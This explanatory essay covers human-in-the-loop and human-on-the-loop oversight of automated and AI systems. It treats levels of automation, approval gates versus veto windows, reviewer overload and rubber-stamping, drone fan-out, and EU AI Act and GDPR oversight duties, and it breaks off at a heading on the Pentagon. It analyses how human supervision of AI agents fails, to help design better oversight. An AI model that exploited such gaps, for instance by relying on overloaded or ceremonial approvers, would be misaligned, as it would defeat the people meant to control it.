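# Humans in the loop, humans on the loop, and training people to work with machine partners

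## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

A person who supervises an automated system usually has one of two roles. A human in the loop must contribute something, most often an approval, before the system's output can take effect. A human on the loop watches a system that runs by default and can stop, change or override it. If no one can affect the decision in time, the human is out of the loop. The terms come from engineering and the debate over autonomous weapons. They now also appear in writing about cars, ships, hospitals and software, where they do not always mean the same thing.

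Imagine an armed drone that finds its own targets. In one version, it picks out a truck, shows it to an operator and fires only if she presses "approve". In the other, it picks out the same truck, starts a thirty-second countdown and fires at the end unless she has pressed "cancel". The sensors, the missile, the operator and even the picture on her screen can be identical. But if she has left her desk, the first drone never fires, while the second carries out a strike that nobody has checked.

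### Control loops and supervisory control

A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. The cycle is a loop because each correction changes the next measurement. Someone driving a car by hand does the same job with their eyes and arms, and is literally in the loop because the steering stops without them.

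The two roles differ only once a computer can run part of the cycle. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, studied this arrangement as supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine that handles the moment-to-moment control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance, especially their arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot of the time could do varied repair work alone. The compromise was to give the computer short, well-defined parts of the job and leave the planning to a person.

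An MIT laboratory of the period had a remote arm that could take a nut off a bolt in this way. The operator put the gripper on the nut and recorded a routine of gripping it, turning it half a circle and pulling. If the arm then measured more than a certain force, the nut was still on its thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. If it measured less, the nut was free. The operator started the routine with a button and could take back control of the arm at any time by pulling on the control stick.

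The computer and the arm form an inner loop, and the operator and the computer form an outer loop around it. The operator is outside the inner loop but inside the outer one, so whether she is "in the loop" depends on which loop the speaker means.

### The ten-level scale

Sheridan and Verplank's report also introduced a scale of ten levels of automation, which orders systems by how much they decide and do without a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* and proposed that designers rate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan and leaves the treatment to a doctor would rate high on analysis and low on action.

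| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
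| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The computer acts |

The third column is not in the original scale, but it follows directly from the second. Its entries change once, between levels 5 and 6. The first drone is at level 5 and the second is at level 6, so they are only one step apart on the scale, the same distance as between a computer that offers a full list of options and one that offers a shortlist.

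Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this step changes the kind of causal role the person has, although the scale presents it as one more increment. They call an approval requirement a gate, because the process cannot continue until someone approves it. They call a veto window a switch, because it can redirect a process that would run without it. They offer the distinction as a complement to the scale, whereas other researchers reject the scale because it assumes that a machine can gain control only as a person loses it. From level 7 upwards, the scale also does not specify whether anyone is on the loop, since that depends on whether the person learns of the action soon enough to intervene.

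In shipping, similar labels can fall on either side of this line. An appendix to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) collects the rival schemes for classifying autonomous vessels. Under the UK marine industry's code, a "directed" vessel acts only with permission, and a "delegated" vessel announces its intention and acts unless the operator objects in time. Bureau Veritas, which certifies ships, uses "human delegated" for the opposite arrangement, in which a person must confirm the vessel's decisions. The American Bureau of Shipping bases its scheme on Sheridan's levels, but classes level 5 as passive decision support and applies "human in the loop" to levels 6 and 7. Under that scheme, a buyer who asked for a human in the loop would get the equivalent of the second drone.

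### Weapons and machine learning

Many people know the three labels from the campaign against autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued for banning such weapons before anyone built them. It presented the three-way division as already in common use. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do both without human input or interaction.

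Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was in effect out of the loop. The second drone could therefore still belong to the banned class despite its cancel button, and it plainly would if the countdown lasted only half a second. A footnote cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but wanted them to have a human override. He thought the oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement". His wording mixes the two roles, since a person on the loop overrides and a person in the loop approves, but his worry is fair for both.

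In machine learning, "in the loop" often has little to do with either role. In a common technique called active learning, a program repeatedly picks out the examples it is least certain about and a person labels them, for instance as pictures of a truck or a bus. The person shapes what the system learns but may have no say in what it later does. Someone who labelled vehicles for the drone's software was "in the loop" in this sense but has no power over any strike. Baum and Laux confine their two roles to systems in operation, so this kind of labelling usually falls outside both.

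These usages all apply to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the role of an agent's user to three sources. The user has to prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as in the debate over weapons. The user's interactions may also serve as training data, as in machine learning. They therefore define "human in the loop" broadly, to include giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data. This definition suits their subject, but a reader cannot tell from such a broad term whether the agent will wait for the user's answer.

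### The gate and the switch defined

Baum and Laux's definitions are narrower and more useful for asking what a supervisor controls. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot effectively produce a decision, by any route, without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can step in to prevent, change or override a decision or the process itself. "By default" means without intervention from anyone outside the process. "Decision" covers any output, including a score, a recommendation or a physical action.

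Baum and Laux are proposing how to use these terms. They deliberately did not survey existing usage, and they defend their terms as apt, understandable across several disciplines, and usable by engineers and regulators. A hospital can use such an analysis to identify which role its doctor holds, but it needs experiments and records to assess whether the doctor will catch a mistake.

The definitions settle some awkward cases, such as a supervisor who watches and chooses not to intervene. If the output needs her sign-off, she is in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. Even a clerk who approves four hundred forms a day without reading them is in the loop. If the output does not need her sign-off, her watching has no causal effect on that output. Baum and Laux do not conclude that the watching is useless, because she would have stopped a defective output.

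When a supervisor intervenes, she is necessary for that outcome, just as a gatekeeper would be. Over a whole series of decisions, though, the gatekeeper is necessary for every outcome and the supervisor only for those she changes.

Their main example is an autonomous car. The driver must confirm each lane change, and so is in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses its own route around traffic, but the driver can override the choice and so is on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes by itself too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver is out of the loop for that stop.

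The driver may still be able to adjust the braking beforehand, for example by setting its sensitivity or the distance at which it triggers. Baum and Laux treat this as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop, in which the person limits what the system may do before it acts and can revise the limits after seeing how it behaves.

The braking case also shows that the definition is imprecise. Read literally, it puts a person on the loop if even one successful intervention is possible. Baum and Laux exclude emergency braking because the human is not "meaningfully" in a position to correct it in real time, but they don't specify how many seconds a person needs for a veto to be meaningful. Human Rights Watch faced the same difficulty with weapons under very limited supervision. Someone has to judge whether a person could use the override in practice.

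### Which decision the label refers to

The same driver holds a different role for each of those functions on a single journey. Whether a system has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is being discussed.

*What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?* is a discussion card for UK defence projects, made with the government's defence laboratory, Dstl. It gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and launches. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the interception. A human is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. The card's definition of "in the loop" requires human input at every stage, so the pilot would not meet it if the loop ran until impact.

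The card also lists a person "over" the loop, who has strategic oversight without detailed control, a person "beside" it, who works alongside the system, and a person "after" it, who reviews what happened. These extra labels do not help much, because each is ambiguous until the speaker says where the loop begins and ends.

This matters for the first drone too. Its operator is in the loop for firing. If software alone chose which trucks to put on her screen, she may have had no part in selecting the targets. A military could say truthfully that a person approves every strike, although no person drew up the list. (Laws and military directives largely have terms of their own, such as "human oversight", with their own tests.)

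### Two senses of "out of the loop"

"Out of the loop" can also describe a person's mental state. After a period of only monitoring, people become worse at noticing a fault and taking over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. A driver whose car has steered itself for an hour may be on the loop, with a working wheel and brake, but have no idea that the lorry ahead has stopped. Conversely, a pilot may follow a missile's flight with full attention but be unable to change it.

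Even researchers who study automated driving don't agree on what the phrase means. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) noted this when they set out to define it in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*. The specialists on their team had started with different ideas of what the loop was.

The other terms for a supervisor's state of mind come from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what will happen next. A mental model is a person's idea of what the machine does, when it fails and why. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Automation bias is following a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

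The drone's operator could fall short in each respect separately. She lacks situation awareness if she has not noticed that the truck has entered a town. Her mental model is poor if she does not know that the software mistakes farm vehicles for rocket launchers at dusk. She shows automation bias if she sees children beside the truck but approves the strike because the screen reads "military". Complacency is harder to establish, because an operator who seldom checks a machine that seldom fails may be dividing her attention sensibly. We would have to know how often the machine is wrong before calling her complacent.

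## What each role can control: time, workload and independence

An approval button lets a person control a decision, but she can use it well only if she has time to examine what she is approving. A cancel button also has a deadline. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the time to use either button can run out.

### How much time an approver has

Suppose a welfare office uses software to decide benefit claims, and a clerk must approve each decision before any money goes out. (The figures here are invented.) If she works eight hours without a break, she has 72 seconds per claim when there are 400 claims a day, and 7.2 seconds when there are 4,000.

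Suppose also that the software gets 1% of claims wrong and that she catches half of its mistakes. On 400 claims it makes four mistakes and she misses two, while on 4,000 it makes 40 and she misses 20. But that assumes she checks a claim as well in 7.2 seconds as in 72, which is unlikely. If she catches only a fifth of the mistakes when she is rushed, she misses 32.

| | 400 claims | 4,000 claims, half of mistakes caught | 4,000 claims, a fifth caught |
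|---|---|---|---|
| Time per claim | 72 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Mistakes by the software | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Mistakes the clerk catches | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| Mistakes that get past her | 2 | 20 | 32 |

The workload is ten times higher in the last column than in the first, and she misses sixteen times as many mistakes. Her manager sees only the mistakes she catches, which have risen from two a day to eight, so he may well think the checking has improved.

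*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) puts this in general terms. Let V be the number of outputs that need review, L the time it takes to review one properly, and C the reviewers' total time. They can review everything properly only if V × L ≤ C. If p is the chance that an output is wrong and d the chance that a reviewer detects the error, then Vp(1 − d) errors get through, and the institution learns of only Vpd. If a proper check of a benefit claim takes three minutes, our clerk can check 160 a day, so 400 is too many.

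Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and L is hard to determine because people disagree about what counts as a proper check. Some evidence for the constraint comes from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less likely to be valid.

Rejections also take time. Suppose the clerk needs ten minutes to write one up. If she catches twenty of the forty mistakes in a day of 4,000 claims, she spends 200 minutes on rejections and has 4.2 seconds for each of the other claims. If she caught all forty, she would have 1.2 seconds for each of the rest. The more mistakes she catches, the further she falls behind, and approving claims is the quickest way to clear the queue.

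More accurate software may not solve this. If the error rate halves but the number of claims rises tenfold, the software makes twenty mistakes a day instead of four. If the workload keeps growing, hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. Naito calculates that at 30% growth a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays it by 2.6 years. The argument is meant for places where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A hospital with a fixed caseload may be able to keep up.

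*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the operator has to slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. Automated rules could handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. Limiting the workload works because a gate can hold actions until they are reviewed. Delaying a claim until tomorrow may be hard on the claimant, but it doesn't cause the office to pay the wrong person.

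### Whether a watcher can act in time

A person on the loop has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the effect becomes impossible to undo. Suppose the drone that fires unless its operator presses "cancel" now gives her only 15 seconds. If she needs eight seconds to notice children beside the truck, seven to understand that the software has missed them, four to decide and three to cancel, she will take 22 seconds. The missile will have fired seven seconds earlier, even though she made no mistake. She can control this strike only if training saves her more than seven seconds or the countdown is made longer.

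The deadline for intervening can fall after the machine acts. If a bank can recall a transfer for an hour, its supervisor has an extra hour to reverse it. An operator who can divert a missile in flight has more time than the launch countdown.

A 22-second response would fit within a thirty-second countdown. But if 22 seconds is only her average, she will sometimes be too late, so it is better to use probabilities. If, to use invented numbers again, she notices 80% of bad strikes, judges 90% of those correctly, and cancels 70% of those in time, she stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504, or about half. Perfect judgment would raise the total only to 56%, and if she can never act in time, she stops none, however well she notices and judges. Experiments on monitoring provide real figures for the first step, noticing.

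Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one is measured on the cases that passed the previous step. Tiredness may make her slower both to notice and to act, in which case averages from separate experiments would give the wrong answer. The result also leaves out the legitimate strikes she cancels, so an operator who cancelled every strike she noticed would score 100% for judgment.

An approver also has to notice and judge, but the process waits for her. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen recall Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer whose job in 1983 was to alert the leadership if the data pointed to a nuclear attack. When his computers reported one, he judged correctly that they had malfunctioned. Leins and Kaspersen say that he had thirty minutes, whereas automated systems now decide in milliseconds.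 By their description, Petrov was an approver, since he could stop the alarm by not passing it on. If the alarm had gone to the leadership by default, he would have had to act to stop it.

Waiting for an operator's approval can cause harm. A ship that needed approval for every defensive shot could not defend itself while its operator hesitated. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) discusses attacks with hypersonic weapons, which leave a defender very little time. It generally favours systems that need an operator's consent, but makes an exception when there is almost no time to respond.

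### How many machines one person can supervise

One person often has to watch several machines at once. Robotics researchers use "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. (Olsen and Goodrich speak of interaction "effort", because thinking about a robot is also work and is hard to time.)

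fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If each drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, it takes up one minute in every ten of the operator's time. She can therefore supervise (9 + 1) ÷ 1 = 10 drones.

This only works if the drones are alike, independent of each other, and never need help two at a time. The operator has to notice each request immediately and deal with a drone as quickly when she has ten as when she has one. Olsen and Goodrich doubted this last condition, since she must remember what every robot is doing. They also pointed out that a slower robot can have a longer neglect time simply because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Its fan-out then goes up although it is no better at the job.

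In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) also accounted for the time drones spend waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If our drones wait two minutes on average, the answer falls from ten to 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

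Cummings and Mitchell then measured waiting in a simulation in which twelve people each supervised four drones attacking air defences. Waiting cut the predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on how the computer helped. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. The reduction in capacity was smallest in the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within thirty seconds. This saved operators some work, but they still failed to notice some problems.

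A different group, whose computer warned them of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, struggled the most. They spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Each version had only three people, so the percentages are rough.

According to *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), neglect time also mixes up how long the robot can manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. If a drone can manage alone for nine minutes but a nervous operator checks it every four, her fan-out is five instead of ten. If she is overconfident and leaves it for fifteen, it needs help for the last six. In the study, the two most common older formulas both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

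Better displays may raise the limit. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six experienced drone pilots a headset showing a miniature 3D model of the site, and had them supervise up to fifteen simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots could keep track of five to ten drones, but with more they mostly reacted to alerts. At that point a pilot is still on the loop for a drone that raises an alert, but perhaps not for one that fails without triggering one. The study tested only six pilots and one display, so it can't establish a safe staffing level for other operations.

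### Before, during and after the decision

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop supervision by when it happens. Suppose the welfare office drops its approval step and the software pays each day's claims at five o'clock unless someone stops them.

A synchronous supervisor watches during the day and can stop a payment before five. An asynchronous supervisor reads the log the next morning. She can have the software corrected, but the previous day's payments have already gone out. An anticipatory supervisor, like the driver who adjusts the emergency braking beforehand, might cap each payment at £2,000.

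Only the synchronous supervisor can change a given decision, but she does not have to be fast. If claims are paid at five o'clock, she can review the whole batch at four, hours after the software processed it, and still be synchronous, whereas opening the log at 5:01 makes her asynchronous because the money has already gone out.

When Baum and Laux say that the anticipatory supervisor cannot change a given decision, they mean that she shapes the whole process and does not judge single cases, even though her limit will block particular payments. The limit will block a sound claim for £2,400 and let through a mistaken one for £1,900. But it requires no reaction time and does not become less effective as the number of claims grows. For that reason, Baum and Laux think anticipatory supervision may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and too often for anyone to follow. *How Could AI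 Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly recommends restricting what a system may do without further authorisation and directing people's attention to the decisions with the greatest potential impact.

Asynchronous review can also limit the damage from errors. If the software starts to misread one kind of form, someone who notices the next morning can stop the problem after a single day.

### Why the supervisor's judgment must be partly her own

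Time does little to help a supervisor who can only repeat the machine's output. For example, a program might miss 10% of tumours on scans, and a doctor reading the scans alone might also miss 10%. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same 1% of tumours, or 10 in every 1,000. If she looks only where the program has put a mark, she will miss at least 100 in every 1,000, because she never finds the ones it missed. A real pair would probably fall between these figures, because faint tumours are hard for both to detect.

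Baum and Laux call an arrangement complementary if the person could in principle have formed the same judgment without the machine, as when a radiologist reads the scan herself and also looks at the program's marks. They call it hybrid if the person could not have done so. Their example is a surgeon who sees the boundaries of hidden tissue through an augmented-reality overlay.

The overlay may well make her a better surgeon, but she can't use what she sees to check it, because she has no view without it.

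The same dependence can build up slowly. An intensive-care doctor may work for years with software that predicts which patients will get worse. She can overrule it at any time, but she has learned from it how to recognize danger, so she may miss the same cases it does. Baum and Laux therefore want the overseer's judgment to be at least partly independent of the system. It shouldn't be completely independent, because she has to know what the system is doing before she can correct it.

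People also correct each other. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends on a professional's relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected by her decisions. If software presents its answer as certain, a doctor may stop asking a colleague and lose a second opinion that did not come from the machine. The paper is an opinion essay that draws on sociology, and it does not test whether such conversations catch more errors. But it gives a good reason to look for independence in these relationships as well as in individual judgment.

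Independence is even harder for someone who also runs the process. The clerk who has to clear 400 claims a day may also be responsible for reporting that the software has become unreliable, and if she stops it, she has to deal with the backlog. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles and that running a system makes her familiar with it, but they worry that she loses critical distance and has a conflict of interest.

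They suggest that the office either have someone outside the process review patterns across many decisions or show the clerk where her judgments differ from an independent benchmark. But an outside reviewer will often arrive after the payments have gone out, so the person who is independent would not be the one who can still stop a payment.

### Does approval count as oversight?

Baum and Laux say that having to approve a step in a process does not by itself make someone an overseer. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They place that role on the loop, so a clerk whose approval is a step in the process is part of what an overseer would monitor.

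A clerk who approves claims without reading them catches no mistakes. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications of language models, separates "ceremonial" sign-off from substantive review for the same reason. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), if people approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than documented.

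But Baum and Laux go further, because their definition excludes even careful approval. A trained clerk might check each of her fifty daily claims against the file and reject the bad ones. Most people would say that she oversees the software. Baum and Laux could reply that she is both approver and overseer, but then every good approver is also an overseer, and the distinction adds little to the fact that she is good at her job. Their more useful point is that an approval step is not evidence of oversight, and the same is true of a dashboard that nobody looks at.

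Cowen and Williams treat in-the-loop control as the stronger form. They say a person in the loop has complete control to start or stop the automation, while a person on the loop controls only its planning. They argue that having to give consent keeps operators engaged, which makes them less likely to trust the machine blindly. That is plausible, but they give no data for it, and a clerk who has to give 4,000 consents a day seems unlikely to stay engaged.

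For a single decision with plenty of time, they are right. The approver can block anything, and if she is away nothing happens. With many decisions, the answer depends on where people spend their attention. Suppose the office lets most of its 4,000 claims through automatically and has the clerk spend twelve minutes on each of the forty that look riskiest. If those claims include twenty of the forty mistakes and she catches them all, the other twenty get past her, compared with thirty-two when she rushed through everything. If the software is bad at picking out risky claims, she may catch none.

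An office can test how well its approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they can do harm, to see whether reviewers notice. The planted errors are the best of these tests, because a low rejection rate could mean either a careless reviewer or very good software.

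### Should we stop talking about loops?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the loop metaphor does more harm than good for decision systems, as they explain in *Humanwashing*. A remote-controlled vehicle has a real control loop. But when software decides on a loan, information comes in from many sources and the decision does not normally go back to them, so there is no loop for a person to be in.

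They also point out that "keep me in the loop" ordinarily means "keep me informed". A company could therefore describe someone who only receives reports as a human in the loop, and its customers would take this to mean that a person is in control. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

The point about geometry is fair, but we can still distinguish a gate from a switch without mentioning loops, by asking whether a loan needs someone's approval or whether someone can veto it. The complaint about vagueness is more serious, because a customer who reads "human in the loop" on a brochure still doesn't know how many cases the human has or how much time they have for each.

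In the Carnegie Council essay, Leins and Kaspersen object mainly to "on the loop", which they say policymakers adopted to move people further from systems. They argue that no one person can understand all of a system's sensors, data and code, that people get bored, that networks add delays, and that automation erodes the skills a supervisor needs. They would rather ask whether to automate the task at all.

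An operator doesn't need to read code to see that the "military truck" is a school bus. Boredom and delay are stronger objections, because they reduce her chances of noticing a mistake and acting in time. But Leins and Kaspersen go too far when they conclude that being on the loop will "almost certainly" not let anyone stop a machine as Petrov did. Whether someone can stop it depends on the deadline, and the supervisor who has until five o'clock has more time than Petrov had. They also describe the original human "in the loop" as someone who could halt the system, which most of the other writers here would call "on the loop".

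Wilson and colleagues advise readers who see the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports it. If a clerk approves every claim, for example, the evidence could be that the clerk caught 45 of the 50 wrong claims planted as a test last month, since approval alone doesn't show that the clerk catches errors.

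## What laws and military directives ask of the supervisor

The most important legal texts here are the EU's AI Act, its data protection law, and the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons. Such texts are good evidence of what their drafters expect from a supervisor, but poor evidence of what she can do. A law can require a benefits office to give a clerk certain powers, and software makers to build systems that let her use them, but it cannot make her notice a wrong claim when she is tired.

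### What the AI Act expects a supervisor to be able to do

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things the system must enable its overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

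| Ability in Article 14 | What it could mean for the benefits clerk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the software misreads handwritten forms, and notices when refusals suddenly double |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | She remembers that the word "refuse" on her screen may sway her |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "risk 80" means an 80% chance of fraud or a rank among other claims |
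| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can pay a claim that the software refused |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She can halt the day's run without losing the claims in progress |

A designer can supply an override and a stop button, but understanding and awareness are states of the clerk's mind, which a designer can only encourage with a clear manual and a good display. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many cases she handles and no minimum time for each, so an office could give her a perfect override button and 4,000 claims a day. A court might decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that pace, but that limit would come from the court's interpretation of the word.

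The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, a concept from psychology. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the duty to enable awareness of the bias falls mainly on the provider, although the bias partly depends on the workplace, which the provider does not control. The duty is also hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to establish what a clerk was aware of. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly, and they want technical standards to follow the research and to hold both provider and deployer accountable. Their criticism seems right, because a clerk may know about automation bias and still approve the wrong claim late in the workday.

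### What the employer must provide

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the welfare office. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. If our clerk needs her manager's signature to pay a claim that the software refused, she can find a mistake but lacks the authority to correct it. "Support" could well include enough time, though the Act does not say so and lets deployers organise their own resources.

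Other duties in Article 26 don't depend on the clerk's alertness. The office must monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell claimants that it uses such software to help decide their cases. If the office has reason to think that the software poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the software and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

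In 2026 the EU weakened a related duty on training. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to have the necessary training, so an office could not use the weaker duty to justify putting an untrained clerk in charge.

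### Two people for a face match

Article 14 requires human approval for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

As with the doctor and the tumour program, the second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people. The Act requires separate checks, but an explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

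The rule also has a large exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Article 26 also usually requires police to request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority when they use such a system to search recorded footage for a suspect or a convicted person. They can make the request beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use. A request made after the search has begun may come too late to prevent an arrest. Police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

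### When the duties start, and who will explain them

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

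Older systems get more time, and some may never have to comply. According to Legal 500, a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using a scoring program from 2026 without providing the oversight that Article 14 describes. Systems intended for public authorities, including the one at our welfare office, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

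There is little official guidance on how to comply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and leave the duties to later guidelines. Legal 500 reported in November 2026 that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version. It also noted that, under the draft, human involvement in a decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so a lender can't avoid the Act just by having an employee approve each score.

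Technical standards are also late. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has officially published for this purpose. In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the German technology association VDE expects the standard EN 18229-1 to turn Article 14 into engineering measures. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

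Regulators will also have to choose how to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies. A checklist can confirm that a supervisor has a stop button, but someone has to watch her work to find out whether she would press it in time.

### Article 22 and the credit score

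Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting an employee at the end of the process and saying that a human decided. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to banks. It argued that it made no decisions, because the bank granted or refused the loan.

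The Court disagreed. According to the law firm Michalsons, it ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. If the score had counted only as preparation, applicants would have struggled to get an explanation, because the bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculates it and the agency would have had no duty to tell them.

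Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because the staff followed the score in almost all cases. In Baum and Laux's terms, a loan officer may be in the loop for the loan even though nobody is for the score. The Court treated the score as the decision, so a person's later approval of the loan did not count as human involvement in that decision.

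According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, the Court relied on the German court's description, in which a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The Court did not study how loan officers work or say what percentage counts as drawing strongly on a score. Even if officers refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, that figure alone does not show whether they read the files.

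The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects even people who have never heard of it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The Court then sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption applied. A more recent proposal for a wider Digital Omnibus would have weakened Article 22, but the digital rights group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states left the change out of a draft compromise.

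### Does each law ask for a different role?

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, requires only that a person be present in the decision, so even a careless approver can satisfy it. They read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring someone who is prepared and positioned to step in when the system goes wrong. A good supervisor under Article 14 might therefore protect people better than the approver Article 22 seems to require.

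The laws are less tidy than this interpretation suggests. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that token human involvement does not count under Article 22, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 22 also provides something like a switch, since a person affected by a fully automated decision can demand that a human intervene if the company relied on consent or a contract to automate it.

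Article 14 requires two people to confirm a face match before anyone acts on it. Its clause on automation bias applies particularly to systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers, many of whom are approvers. Baum and Laux are right that being present is different from being capable, but both laws cover people in both roles.

### What the Pentagon means by human judgment

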